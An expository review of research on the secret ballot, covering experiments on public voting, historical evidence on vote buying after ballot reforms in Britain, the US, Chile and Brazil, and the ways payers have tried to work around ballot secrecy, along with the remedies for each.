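Morton and Ou (2015), in *The Secret Ballot and Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether people vote less selfishly in public. They divided New York University students into groups of ten, with six in the majority and four in the minority. In one type of election, a win for party A paid each majority member 25 dollars and each minority member 5, while a win for party B paid them 18 and 23. A win for B therefore paid the majority less but raised the group's total from 170 dollars to 200. Voting cost 2 dollars, and the researchers drew one ballot at random to decide the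 winner, so any vote could decide the election. In the public version, they revealed the votes only after everyone had chosen.

Majority members voted for B 38 percent of the time in public and 8 percent in secret. But when B's victory paid everyone 20 dollars, the figures were 11 and 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later rounds of a longer run of that election, majority members voted for B slightly less often in public than in secret. They mostly abstained, 75 percent of the time in public and 56 percent in secret. Some people apparently avoided looking selfish by not voting, which still helped B.

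The 38 percent is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from twelve students who each voted eight times, and the statistical test seems to treat their 96 votes as if 96 people had cast them. In other sessions, where the size of the majority changed between elections, a few minority members publicly voted for the majority's party even though its victory was worse for them and for the group as a whole. None did so in secret, so public voting seems to have encouraged conformity as well as generosity.

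The main weakness in the claim that voters would feel pressure to be reasonable is conformity, since the vote that is easiest to defend in front of other people is often just the popular one. Vermeule's *Open-Secret Voting* discusses the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's proposal that assemblies vote openly and then again in secret, because members may hide their real opinions in an open vote. The Italian parliament did something similar on certain bills in the 1970s and 1980s.

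Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, measured the effect on a real controversy. They asked 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to vote on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's sports, and told them that the head of the university would see the totals. About 80 percent of the students thought a vote in favour was more socially acceptable than a vote against. The researchers randomly assigned students to vote anonymously, with their names attached, or under a system that let them choose when to reveal their votes.

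| | Anonymous | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% |
| Voted against, among all students | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| Voted in favour, among those who voted | 44.6% | 63.6% |

The proposal lost the anonymous vote and won the public one. In the public vote, the share voting against fell by about 20 percentage points, while the share of all students voting in favour rose by only about 5, and most of the difference was in abstentions. That weakens the case a supporter of open voting could make, that publicity led students to think harder about fairness to others. Brennan and Pettit want publicity to make voters give reasons for their choices, but here it seems to have made many students abstain.

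Under the third system, each voter's name appeared beside their vote only if a large enough share of the others had voted the same way, and each voter chose that share. The results were very close to those of the anonymous vote, yet the researchers could publish a third of the students' votes. This might suit a university committee that wants some record of who supported what. It would not suit an election in which people sell votes, because the secrecy is optional, as it is with VoiceVote, and a voter could set the share at zero to guarantee that the payer would see the vote.

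Brennan and Pettit's argument also depends on controlling bribery and intimidation without secrecy. They think many modern societies could do this, and regard the secret ballot as an unhappy necessity in those that could not. According to Morton and Ou, Brennan and Pettit suggested sending people to different voting booths depending on their choice. A payer could then stand outside and watch which booth each voter entered, much as party agents once watched for the colour of a ticket. In the compliance condition, this raises p from almost zero to one, so the voter who would not keep a 20-dollar bargain in secret would now keep one for 5 dollars.

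Other laws would then have to stop vote buying, and the English and American bribery laws struggled to do that while voting was open. Brennan and Pettit could reply that voters today are richer and depend less on landlords and employers, which raises c and makes threats less frightening. That may be true in some countries. But low bribery under a secret ballot is poor evidence that a country could do without one, because secrecy may be what keeps bribery low.

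## What happened to vote buying when the ballot became secret

Researchers can test the case for secrecy by comparing elections before and after the ballot changed in Britain, the American states, Chile and Brazil. These comparisons suggest that a bought vote became worth less to buyers, who moved some of their money to other kinds of bribery. It is harder to say how much bribery the secret ballot prevented, because nobody kept an honest count of bribes. Voters were also getting richer, which would have made their votes more expensive even without secrecy, and in some places the new ballot kept illiterate people from voting.

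### British bribes after 1872

Kam (2016), in *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, collected bribe prices and campaign spending for more than 500 parliamentary elections from election petitions filed between 1820 and 1906. Teorell and colleagues summarise the main result as the secret ballot halving the price of a bribe, to below wage levels. Candidates also spent a larger share of their money on treating and on turnout buying, which is paying likely supporters to vote.

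The voter in the earlier example shows why the price would fall. Under open voting he wants at least 5 dollars, because he has to vote for B to get the money. Under the secret ballot he can take the money and vote for A, so even 1 dollar leaves him better off. The payer also offers less. If a vote for B is worth 30 dollars to him and only half the people he pays vote for B, he will pay each person at most 15 dollars.

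Turnout buying would also lower the average price. A man who already supports the candidate needs only enough money to make up for the trouble of voting, so part of the fall in price may be because candidates were buying turnout instead of votes.

The commissioners who investigated the 1880 election thought the secret ballot had not had "the slightest effect in checking bribery" and had let many voters take money from both sides, according to PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box*. Their one hope was that a briber could no longer be sure he was getting anything for his money. Their account is compatible with Kam's result. A voter who sells to both sides takes two bribes instead of one, so bribes can become more common while each one buys less. The commissioners also went to places with a reputation for corruption, so they would have missed any town where bribery had stopped.

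Kam's prices have a similar bias, since they come from elections that somebody suspected and could afford to challenge. During the period he studied, Parliament also handed petitions to judges in 1868 and limited candidates' spending in 1883. *The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain* (2008), a conference paper that also used bribe prices, concluded that earlier changes to the petition rules were the critical factor in the decline of corruption. But the corrupt election of 1880 came 12 years after judges took over petitions and eight years after the Ballot Act, so neither reform had a quick effect on the worst places.

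The secret ballot seems to have helped some voters resist threats. After the Conservatives gained a seat at a by-election in 1873, Lord Salisbury observed that secrecy had hidden many defections from the Liberals, meaning that workers in the towns could now defy Liberal employers without losing their jobs. At the general election of 1874, voters in many Irish constituencies went against powerful landowners and elected 58 MPs who wanted self-government for Ireland. The campaign for self-government was new, though, so some of these voters may have gained a reason to defy their landlords as well as a safe way to do it.

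### Connecticut's vote sellers and New York's newspapers

The best-known estimate of vote selling in the United States comes from J. J. McCook, who wrote about Connecticut in 1892. According to *From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2015), he estimated that 16 percent of the state's voters were for sale, at prices from 2 to 20 dollars. His evidence came from small towns and city wards, and he was estimating how many people would sell their votes, which could be more than the number who did. A high figure also helped his argument, in *Venal Voting*, for striking pensioners, farm workers and unskilled labourers off the voting rolls.

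*Secret ballot protects incumbency advantage*, an article by the economist Jac Heckelman, cites a larger claim by a writer named Speed that 170,000 vote sellers were "employed for the day" in New York City. Speed published this in 1905, 15 years after New York's first ballot law. If he was describing his own time, the figure suggests that the law had not stopped vote buying.

Not everyone believed claims of fraud under open voting. According to the University of Virginia, Abraham Lincoln told the Illinois legislature in 1840 that such claims about the state's elections were groundless and that the people making them had dishonest motives. Party workers also made cheating riskier by watching for it on the other side.

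For *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) searched New York newspapers systematically for stories about elections, so as not to rely on single anecdotes. They wanted to test Philip Converse's claim that the secret ballot had lowered turnout by reducing rural corruption. According to Guenther's *Voting Alone*, they found that around the time of the reform, references to vote buying declined, while references to paying people to stay at home, which parties could still check, increased.

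Newspaper stories are an imperfect measure of bribery, because editors took sides and new methods were more newsworthy than old ones. New York's parties also seem to have changed their methods even though the state's 1890 law still let parties hand ballots to voters.

Didi Kuo and Jan Teorell found similar evidence in a database they built of 465 election petitions sent to the U.S. House of Representatives between 1860 and 1940. Because the states adopted the Australian ballot at different times, they could partly separate its effect from nationwide changes. After the reform, accusations of outright bribery and intimidation fell. Accusations of padding the electoral rolls rose, as did accusations of stuffing ballot boxes, which does not require trusting any voter.

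An accusation is not a proven offence, and some bribery may have continued without petitions because a losing candidate who cannot see how bribed voters voted has a weaker case. In Costa Rica, a study of more than 1,200 accusations between 1901 and 1948 found that after the country adopted the Australian ballot in 1927, parties stopped complaining about matters such as polling stations opening late and complained instead about more serious fraud. Teorell and colleagues explain that secrecy had left parties with few options except threats and force.

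### Turnout as a measure of bribery

Because bribery is secret, many researchers study turnout, which officials record at every election. They assume that some people voted only because they hoped to be paid.

In Aidt and Jensen's model, people vote if their satisfaction from voting, plus the bribe they can expect, is worth at least as much as the trouble of going. Suppose a man values the time the trip takes at 3 dollars and the satisfaction of voting at 2 dollars, and he has a one in ten chance of a 20-dollar bribe. Voting is worth 4 dollars to him on average, so he goes. If the ballot becomes secret and nobody offers bribes any more, voting is worth only 2 dollars to him, and he stays at home.

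Heckelman used this reasoning in 1995 to study elections for state governor. Aidt and Jensen repeated his analysis with 1,408 elections in 48 states between 1870 and 1950. They compared turnout within each state before and after the reform, and allowed for changes that affected every state in the same year. The Australian ballot lowered turnout by about 5.6 percentage points, poll taxes by 19 and literacy tests by 8. The estimate for the ballot is the least certain of the three and is only just statistically significant.

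Even an exact figure would not reveal how many people had sold their votes. A man who sold his vote in 1888 might have voted for free in 1892, and he would not show up in the 5.6 points. McCook's 16 percent could therefore be right even though turnout fell by much less. Turnout can also move for reasons that have little to do with bribes:

| What happens after the reform | Turnout | Bribery or threats |
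|---|---|---|
| Parties stop buying votes | Falls | Bribery falls |
| Parties pay opponents to stay at home | Falls | Bribery continues |
| Parties pay supporters to go to the poll | Holds up or rises | Bribery continues |
| Frightened voters feel safe enough to vote | Rises | Threats lose their force |
| People who cannot read the ballot give up | Falls | Little direct effect |
| Party workers stop casting false votes | Falls | Little direct effect |

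Parties can do the second and third of these together, as in the model in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy 2012), and the effects on turnout may then cancel out. In Germany, where employers and officials often threatened voters, turnout rose when the ballot became secret. A researcher who used turnout to measure bribery would conclude that the German reform had increased bribery.

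The long argument between Converse and Walter Dean Burnham centred on the last row. Burnham thought the crowds at nineteenth-century American polls were real voters who cared about politics, and that turnout fell because the parties later lost influence over them. Converse and Jerrold Rusk thought that changes in election law explained much of the fall, and that fraud had inflated the earlier figures. Cox and Kousser found some support for both sides in New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916, and the elections around 1890 fitted Converse and Rusk best. But they concluded that neither theory fitted the detailed figures and the newspapers well, and they proposed combining the two.

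### Ballot layout, canvassing and neighbours

If turnout fell because secrecy ended the trade in votes, it should have fallen under every secret ballot. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) tested this with elections for governor from 1870 to 1910. Some states printed "party column" ballots, which grouped candidates by party, and others printed "office bloc" ballots, which grouped them by office. Turnout fell significantly in the states with office bloc ballots but did not fall in those with party columns.

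The two layouts hid the vote equally well, so this result is a serious problem for the theory that secrecy caused the decline. An office bloc ballot takes more reading, because someone who wants to support one party has to find its candidate for each office, while on a party column ballot he can go straight down the list. The result is easier to explain if the new ballot discouraged people who read badly or did not want to spend long in the booth.

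Comparing turnout between states with different ballot layouts is inconclusive because states chose their own layouts. States with powerful parties may have been more likely to print party columns, and those parties may also have been better at getting people to the polls, including through payment. Turnout could then have stayed high in the party column states even if secrecy had made votes harder to buy there.

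The reform also made lawful campaigning less worthwhile. A party ticket carried the party's candidates for every office, from president to town clerk. A party worker who put a ticket in a man's hand and walked him to the poll had very probably won a vote for the whole list. With an official ballot, the same man might vote for the other side in the booth, so parties had less reason to fetch anyone they were unsure of. Guenther notes that turnout fell most where elections were close, where parties had worked hardest to bring people in. A decline in either bribery or honest canvassing could produce that pattern.

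Guenther looked at elections to state legislatures in 18 states and found that turnout dropped steeply even where parties had had no incentive to buy votes. He suggests that people had gone to the poll partly because friends and neighbours would see them take a ticket. This is another reason to doubt that everyone who stopped voting had been paid, but the evidence is indirect. Guenther infers the social pressure from the drop in turnout that remains after allowing for the parties' incentives, and a party could have had reasons to pay for votes that he did not measure.

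### Whether rising incomes weakened the trade first

Aidt and Jensen argue that the vote trade was already shrinking before the ballot became secret, and that this made reform possible. In their model, the price of a vote depends on how much the voter cares about the result and how much he needs the money. Suppose the voter who wants 5 dollars to switch from A to B becomes twice as rich. He still cares as much about the election, but an extra dollar may now matter only half as much to him, so he wants 10 dollars. People who move to a city or find work in a factory also escape the landlord who used to watch them, so their votes are harder to control.

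A party that relies on bribes has a reason to block the secret ballot, but the reason gets weaker as votes become more expensive. Suppose a party of landowners wins 60 percent of elections under open voting and would win 40 percent under secrecy. Winning is worth 1,000 pounds to it, and it spends 100 pounds on bribes at each election. Open voting is then worth 200 pounds per election to the party, or 100 after paying for the bribes. If the price of a vote doubles, the party might spend the same amount, buy half as many votes, and win only 50 percent of the time. Open voting would then be worth 100 pounds, which is what the party spends on bribes, so it would gain nothing by putting effort into fighting the reform in parliament.

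To test this, Aidt and Jensen studied when 14 countries adopted an effective secret ballot between 1820 and 1913, starting with the Netherlands in 1849. A country that was average in every respect had a 0.3 percent chance of reform in any one year. A country with income per person one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely figures are spread) had a 2.6 percent chance. The effect was smaller among the American states, where the same increase in income per worker raised the yearly chance from 0.21 to 0.37 percent. States where the largest farms held more of the land adopted the ballot later. The size of the electorate made little difference.

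Richer places did tend to reform sooner, and the link remained when Aidt and Jensen compared each of the 14 countries only with its own past. It is less certain that the price of votes was the reason, because income rises along with many other things. Aidt and Jensen found that the growth of national party organisations could not explain most of the pattern, but they accept that they cannot separate the cost of bribes from every other possible cause. Heckelman suggests a more cynical motive, that sitting politicians expected to do well under a secret ballot because challengers could no longer bribe voters to remove them.

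Aidt and Jensen also looked at turnout for signs that the vote market had been shrinking. If bribery had already declined in the more modern places, ending it there should have reduced turnout less. The American figures fit. According to one of their estimates, the Australian ballot lowered turnout by about 12 percentage points in a state where people averaged three years of schooling, and by about 7 points where they averaged four. Where the average was above roughly five and a third years, turnout rose. The model cannot explain a rise, and Aidt and Jensen suggest that educated people may have enjoyed voting more when they could do it in private.

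Illiteracy could explain the same figures. A ballot that voters have to read will keep more people from voting in a state with little schooling, whether or not anyone there had been buying votes. A related theory is that elites adopted the ballot to exclude people who could not read. Aidt and Jensen reply that better-schooled states were more likely to adopt it. That is evidence about why states passed the law, but the law could still have kept illiterate people from voting.

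Their British test is weaker. It compares turnout in the 1868 and 1874 elections across 65 single-seat constituencies, using people per house to measure how urban each was. It excludes constituencies with more seats because people there could cast several votes, so the totals do not show how many people voted. Turnout held up better in the crowded constituencies, but a difference that large would appear by chance about six times in a hundred. With only one election on each side of the reform, the test also could not separate the effect of the secret ballot from anything else that changed in those six years.

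Bribe prices are better evidence on this question, because the two explanations predict opposite changes. Richer voters should ask for more money, while secrecy should make their votes cheaper. Kam found that prices halved after 1872, so higher incomes cannot have been the main cause of that fall. Aidt and Jensen may still be right about the years before 1872. Their model requires only that the trade had become less useful to its defenders by the time of the reform, not that it had disappeared. Teorell and colleagues take this view, and describe the secret ballot as the final blow to a market that was already shrinking.

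### Landlords in Chile and readers in Brazil

Chile adopted the Australian ballot in 1958. Until then, landowners could largely count on the votes of the people who lived and worked on their estates. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties lost support and land prices fell after the reform.

The fall in land prices is unusual evidence because it does not rely on anybody admitting to a crime. Suppose an estate earned its owner 100 pesos a year from crops, and control over the workers' votes was worth another 20 in political favours. A buyer would pay for an income of 120. Once the workers could vote in secret, the buyer would get only the crops and would pay less. Baland and Robinson interpret the fall this way. Buyers might also have feared that weaker right-wing parties could not protect landowners from taxes or from losing their land, which would lower prices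 even for estates whose owners had never controlled votes. But that fear would itself have come from the right losing votes under the new ballot.

Brazil introduced its official ballot in stages, beginning with the elections for president and vice-president in 1955. Other offices followed, at different times in different states. Daniel Gingerich's *Can Institutions Cure Clientelism?* (2013) uses these differences in timing to study town-by-town results for the lower house and the senate between 1958 and 1962. They let him compare how results changed in states that adopted the new ballot with how they changed in states that had not, and then compare offices that used the new ballot with offices that still used the old one. An economic boom or a popular politician could produce a false result only by affecting the same states and offices as the new ballot at the same time.

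He found that the new ballot moved power from the right to the left, as in Chile, but did not greatly weaken the local brokers who delivered votes for politicians. It also greatly increased the share of wasted votes, which counted for nobody, presumably because many poor people could not read the new ballot well enough to fill it in.

Gingerich (2019), in *Ballot Reform as Suffrage Restriction*, used local results from 1945 to 1964 to argue that the main effect of Brazil's official ballot was to make voting extremely difficult for poor and dependent people rather than to free them. Parliamentary debates showed that politicians had expected and wanted this. Tennessee's Democrats had supported the Australian ballot for a similar reason in 1889.

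The Brazilian findings make the Chilean ones harder to interpret. If a farm worker used to vote for the right because his landlord told him to, the right's share falls whether he becomes free to choose another party or spoils his ballot because he cannot read it. The worker gains only in the first case, so a researcher has to look at wasted votes and turnout as well as who won.

Voters may also need another source of political information once nobody tells them how to vote. Fergusson, Riaño and Song, in *Media, Secret Ballot, and Democratization in the US*, compared American areas before and after the reform. Where local newspapers had many readers, the press helped reduce party loyalty and support for dominant parties.

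### Which effects are well supported

The strongest evidence shows that vote buyers changed their methods. It comes from British candidates' spending, New York newspapers and petitions to Congress, which are unlikely to share the same errors. Secrecy also fairly clearly made buying votes directly less worthwhile, since the price of a vote fell in Britain and accusations of bribery fell in America. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much bribery secrecy prevented. The 5.6-point fall in American turnout is a poor measure of this, because the layout of the ballot may account for much of the fall.

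The harm to people who could not read is well established for Brazil, where the staggered reform allowed a better comparison than in any of the other cases. The American results on ballot layout and schooling are consistent with the same harm but less conclusive.

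## How payers work around a secret ballot

A payer who cannot see a vote can still see who goes to the poll, how many votes a candidate gets at each polling station and who wins. Payers have used all three as substitutes. Others rely on voters' gratitude or on their mistaken belief that someone is watching. Some obtain proof of the vote, for instance by asking for a photograph of the ballot. Most of these methods have a remedy, but several of the remedies make voting harder or another kind of cheating easier.

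### Paying people to vote or to stay at home

In 2004, five Democratic Party workers in East St. Louis, Illinois, offered poor people cigarettes, beer, medicine and $5 to $10 to get them to the polls. The workers didn't need to see any ballots, because they expected these people to vote Democratic. Prosecutors won convictions against all five. One of the workers testified that "if you didn't give them anything, then they wouldn't come out", according to *Varieties of Clientelism* by Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter.

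Abstention buying, paying likely opponents not to vote, is just as easy to check. In Guyana politicians have bought opponents' identity cards, and in the Philippines they have bused opposing voters out of the district. Cox and Kousser found evidence that New York's parties turned to abstention buying in the 1890s.

An abstention by an A supporter is worth half as much as a switched vote to a payer who wants B to win, because it takes a vote from A without giving one to B. The payer therefore has to pay more people. Suppose 55 people plan to vote for A and 45 for B, and five more B supporters will stay at home unless someone pays them 2 dollars each for the trip. Each A supporter wants 5 dollars to vote for B, or 3 dollars to stay at home.

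Under open voting, the payer brings out the five B supporters for 10 dollars and buys three of A's votes for 15. B wins by 53 to 52, for 25 dollars. Under a secret ballot, the payer brings out the same five people and pays six of A's supporters a total of 18 dollars to stay at home. B wins by 50 to 49, for 28 dollars. Secrecy raises the cost by 3 dollars, but six of A's supporters now act against their preference instead of three.

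Morgan and Vardy reach the same result in a more general model. Paying for abstention is never the best plan under open voting, but under a secret ballot the best plan is to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay away. More people then act against their real preferences than under open voting. In their model, secrecy may even make an election cheaper to buy, though it does not in this example. The result matters most for a payer who will spend whatever it takes to win. With only 25 dollars, the payer in the example could at best tie.

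Compulsory voting is the usual remedy for paying people to stay home or to turn out. A fine for not voting makes abstentions more expensive to buy and gives people a reason to vote without being paid. But Gans-Morse and colleagues predict that it also pushes payers back toward buying votes, because everyone who might sell one is now at the polls. Payers mostly waste that money if the ballot is really secret, so compulsory voting works best where they have no other way to check how people voted.

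### Paying by the results of a polling station

Officials count the votes in public and often publish a total for each polling station. Rueda (2015), in *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, models a broker who uses these totals. The broker pays voters now and promises to pay them again at the next election, but only if her candidate's votes at the station reach a certain number. She doesn't need to know how any of them voted, or even how many of them voted for her candidate.

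Suppose each paid voter would lose 5 dollars' worth of satisfaction by voting for B and expects another 20 dollars at the next election if B reaches the threshold. The unpaid voters at the station are equally likely to vote for either candidate. The broker sets the threshold at the total she expects B to get if everyone she paid keeps the bargain. One paid voter's choice then affects the later payment only when a vote for B would bring B's total exactly to the threshold.

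| Unpaid voters at the station | Chance that one paid vote decides whether B reaches the threshold | Value of that chance if the future payment is 20 dollars | Future payment needed to outweigh 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | $5.47 | $18 |
| 100 | 8% | $1.59 | $63 |
| 400 | 4% | $0.80 | $125 |

The promise of 20 dollars is enough only at the smallest station. Even there, the broker often punishes people who kept their word. When everyone who made the bargain votes for B, the total still falls short 36 percent of the time because too few of the unpaid voters chose B. If one of them cheats, that rises to 64 percent. This increase gives a voter a reason to keep the bargain.

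The size of the polling station no longer matters if the broker knows how the unpaid people will vote, because one missing vote shows up in a total of any size. Rueda also finds that voters who care about each other are easier to buy. If one voter cheats, all the neighbours may lose their next payment, and someone who would happily deceive a broker may not want to do that to the neighbours.

Colombia offers a good test because it publishes results for each polling station and limits most stations to 400 registered voters. A precinct with 401 voters is therefore split into two stations of about 200 each. Towns just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so any difference in vote buying probably comes from station size. Rueda (2017), in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, found more vote buying where stations were smaller, using a survey and reports from election monitors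 and citizens. Reports can miss a lot of bribery, but people just above the cutoff have no obvious reason to be more willing to make them.

In *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption*, Rueda and Ruiz used the same rule to study what happened after the election. A 10 percent rise in reports of vote buying increased the chance that the winning mayor later faced prosecution for misconduct in office by 4.8 percentage points. The charges were mostly for embezzlement and breaking public contracting rules, not electoral offences.

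Parties can also use vote totals to watch their own brokers, who might keep the money instead of handing it out. In Mexico, precincts divided into more polling stations had higher turnout and gave more votes to two of the main parties, according to Political Science Now's *How Turnout Buying Depends Upon the Party's Capacity to Monitor Brokers*.

Publishing totals only for larger areas is the obvious remedy, but detailed results help people catch officials who change the numbers while adding them up. A government that publishes only a national total can cheat by altering that one figure, because nobody can check it against the local counts. Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025), in *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, compared elections in 123 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2020. When a country began publishing much more detailed results, experts'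 ratings of irregularities at its elections fell by 56 percent of their average level. Handouts to voters did not seem to increase.

Honest governments may be more willing to publish details, so the comparison does not prove that publication reduced fraud. A national rating could also miss an increase in bribery in a few small towns. Rueda and colleagues suggest that corrupt politicians may already have seen the detailed results privately, which would also explain why handouts did not increase. If so, withholding the results would hide them from observers but not from payers. Mixing the ballots from several boxes before counting would hide the small totals from both, but observers could no longer check each station's count.

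### Paying only if the candidate wins

The final result is public even if officials publish nothing else. *The Endurance and Eclipse of the Controlled Vote* (Gingerich and Medina, 2013) describes a broker who promises a fixed benefit to everyone in a visible group, such as the tenants of one estate or the members of one trade, if the broker's candidate wins. The broker has to know who belongs to the group but not how they voted. The Roman candidates who promised money to a whole tribe did much the same.

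Whether this works depends on the size of the electorate. Suppose the benefit is worth 100 dollars to each voter. In an evenly divided village with 100 other voters, one vote has about an 8 percent chance of deciding the election, so voting for B is worth 8 dollars, and the voter who wanted 5 dollars will vote for B. In a town of 10,000, the chance is about 0.8 percent, so voting for B is worth only 80 cents. Gingerich and Medina likewise find that large electorates tend to drive brokers out of business. They compare their model with elections in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais.

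Larger districts therefore help if the broker cannot see results for smaller areas. The broker also has to provide the benefit to everyone in the group, including people who voted for A or would have voted for B anyway. A politician can avoid that expense by promising public money, which is usually lawful.

### Betting with voters

A bet can disguise the same bargain. A candidate's agent bets a voter 20 dollars to 1 that the agent's own candidate will lose. If the candidate wins, the agent pays the voter 20 dollars.

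English courts in the eighteenth century enforced many ordinary bets, so a voter might have been able to sue for a bribe by disguising it as a bet. The courts prevented this by refusing to enforce bets like the one in *Allen v. Hearn*, which two voters made on the election of an MP before the poll opened. *Bunn v. Riker*, a New York case of 1809, lists the reasons of the judges in *Allen*, including that the bet was corrupt and of a dangerous tendency. In a case about an election in Bristol, Lord Mansfield dismissed the claim as soon as the lawyer had described the bet, because he thought it was a cover for bribery.

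Some American courts went further and refused to enforce election bets even between people who could not vote, since a person with money on the result has a reason to bribe those who can. In *Gregory v. King* (1871), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a bet on a presidential election was just as harmful if it concerned the result in another state.

Many of these rules are still in force. *More than half of states restrict betting on elections* (Dayak, 2026) reports that 23 states ban election betting entirely and nine ban it in some circumstances. Delaware and New York take the vote away from people convicted of betting on elections. A Wisconsin law from 1849 bars anyone who has bet on an election from voting in it.

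These laws have become important again because of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Someone who buys a contract on B for 30 cents gains 70 cents if B wins. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, tried to stop the company Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. According to FindLaw, it argued in part that the contracts could give people a financial incentive to vote for particular candidates. Ifrah Law reports that a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled for Kalshi in September 2024 on the ground that elections are not "gaming". The commission has since changed sides and sued several states to stop them from regulating these markets.

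In 2026 Wisconsin's election commission warned voters that betting on an election could disqualify their ballots. Commissioner Ann Jacobs said people should not vote for a worse candidate just because it would "line a voter's pocket". Kalshi called the law voter suppression and argued that betting gives people a reason to vote, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi attacks Wisconsin law banning election bets as 'voter suppression'* (2026). The state's chief election administrator admitted to InGame that her agency could not police bets on the platforms.

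An ordinary bet gives a voter in a large election very little reason to change sides, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. The danger is greater in small local races and with people who can affect more than one vote. Levy (2026) reports in *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* that in August 2026 Kalshi gave a three-year suspension to Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, for trading on her own race. Tennessee has made it a felony to try to influence an event after trading on it.

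A payer could also use prediction markets to make a group promise. He could buy contracts that pay out if B wins and give them to voters. The exchange would pay the voters, so they would not have to trust him to hand over the money, as they must in every other bargain of this kind. In a large electorate, the contracts would work better on people who can get their friends to vote than on people who can deliver only their own vote.

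### Making voters doubt that the ballot is secret

A payer who cannot see how people vote can still pretend to know. The offer of money may itself make this believable, since voters may wonder why anyone would pay for a vote they could not check.

Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, tested this with 1,043 people in Mexico. They asked participants to imagine supporting one of the two leading candidates in an election. Half read that a broker for the other candidate had offered them goods, and half read that he had not. Participants then rated how likely it was that the broker could find out how they voted, from 0 (not likely at all) to 3 (very likely).

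The average was 1.224 with the offer and 1.043 without it. The share who thought it very likely rose from 11.8 to 16.3 percent. The change is small, and the offer was imaginary. But about 60 percent of those who imagined no offer already thought there was some chance the broker could find out, so many Mexicans seem to doubt the ballot's secrecy before anyone approaches them.

Ascencio and Chang explain the change with a model in which some candidates can check votes and punish cheats, and others can't. Only those who can check offer gifts, so a voter who gets a gift concludes that their vote will be checked. This can happen even if such candidates are very rare.

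They then had 70 students in Abu Dhabi play the game for money. When later asked about a candidate who offered a gift, 83 percent of the students thought the candidate could check votes, compared with 10 percent for a candidate who offered nothing. A gift raised the estimated chance of a vote for the candidate from 6 to 63 percent.

However, the experiment gave candidates who could not check votes no reason to bluff by giving gifts. A gift cost the candidate 40 tokens, and winning a vote from the opponent was worth exactly 40 tokens on average. In a real election a vote may be worth much more than the gift, so candidates who cannot check votes also have a good reason to give gifts. Voters who know this can infer less from a gift about whether the candidate can check their votes.

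Election officials can respond by showing voters how the ballot works before payers reach them. They also have to keep party agents far enough from the booths that nobody can plausibly claim to have seen how someone voted.

### Gratitude

Some voters keep the bargain even when they are sure that nobody can see their ballot, because they feel they owe the payer something. In Ascencio and Chang's experiment, a gift raised the chance of a vote for the candidate by 51 percentage points even among students whose beliefs about whether the candidate could check their vote did not change. The increase was 78 points among students whose beliefs changed completely. Gratitude may explain part of the 51-point increase, although some students in that group may have believed all along that the candidate could check.

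Payers look for people who feel obliged to return a favour. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter, in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity* (2012), found that party middlemen in rural Paraguay tended to target people who returned favours. A party worker in Argentina claimed he could tell how his neighbours had voted by whether they could look him in the eye afterward, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why the Secret Ballot Isn't Enough*. Parties there printed their own ballots for national elections until 2025, and one worker might give a voter the money, the ballot and a seat on the party's bus. The voter could still pick up another party's ballot at the polling station, but by then had accepted three favours.

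Improving ballot secrecy does little when voters repay gifts out of gratitude, so reformers have tried persuasion. Before Uganda's 2016 election, civil-society groups held village meetings to convince people that they could take a gift and still vote as they liked. The campaign weakened the sense of obligation, which hurt incumbents most because they had been buying most of the votes. Challengers responded by buying more votes in the villages the campaign reached, and vote buying did not fall overall. However, challengers won more votes, and public services in those villages improved.

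### Passing ballots along and photographing them

A payer can also try to get proof of how someone voted despite the secret ballot. The Tasmanian dodge, in which pre-marked ballots pass from one voter to the next, is still used. Italians call it the "dancing ballot". Italy responded in 2017 by adding a numbered tear-off slip to its ballot papers, much like the one Quebec used in the nineteenth century.

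Phones have made it easier for payers to check votes, because a voter can photograph the marked ballot in the booth and send the payer the picture. American courts disagree about whether a state may forbid this. In 2014, New Hampshire banned voters from sharing pictures of their marked ballots, with a fine of up to $1,000. Three voters sued, and in *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016) a federal appeals court struck down the ban as a violation of free speech. The state had received no complaints of vote buying since at least 1976, and the judges thought it should punish people who bought votes instead of everyone who shared a picture.

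Another appeals court let Michigan enforce its ban in the 2016 election, mainly because a change so close to polling day could have caused confusion (*Crookston v. Johnson*). In *Silberberg v. Board of Elections* (2017), a federal judge in New York upheld the state's 1890 ban. He reasoned that the lack of recent cases could mean the law was working.

The New York judge's reasoning about the evidence is stronger. If a ban keeps payers from getting proof, there will be few cases for the state to cite. But New Hampshire had also gone decades without complaints before its 2014 change, when many voters already carried cameras, so the lack of cases there may have had other causes. Neither state's record shows how much vote buying would result from allowing photographs where payers are already active, as they were in Ekiti.

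A photograph is also imperfect proof, because a voter can mark the paper for B, take the picture, and then tell officials that they made a mistake and need a new paper. Letting voters replace a spoiled paper without giving a reason therefore protects them even if officials cannot stop them from taking pictures. The payer can demand a video that follows the paper into the box, but that is harder to film unnoticed. Italy has banned camera phones from the booth since 2008, but the ban works only if voters hand over their phones.

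### Voting by post

Postal voting lets the payer check a vote about as easily as voting by voice did. He can watch the voter fill in the ballot at home and then post it himself. He can also buy a blank ballot with a signed envelope and fill in the ballot later.

Governments allow postal voting despite the risk of vote buying because many people who are ill, disabled or far from home could not vote otherwise. Limiting postal votes to those people reduces the number of ballots that could be sold, but leaves the people most dependent on others with the least secrecy.

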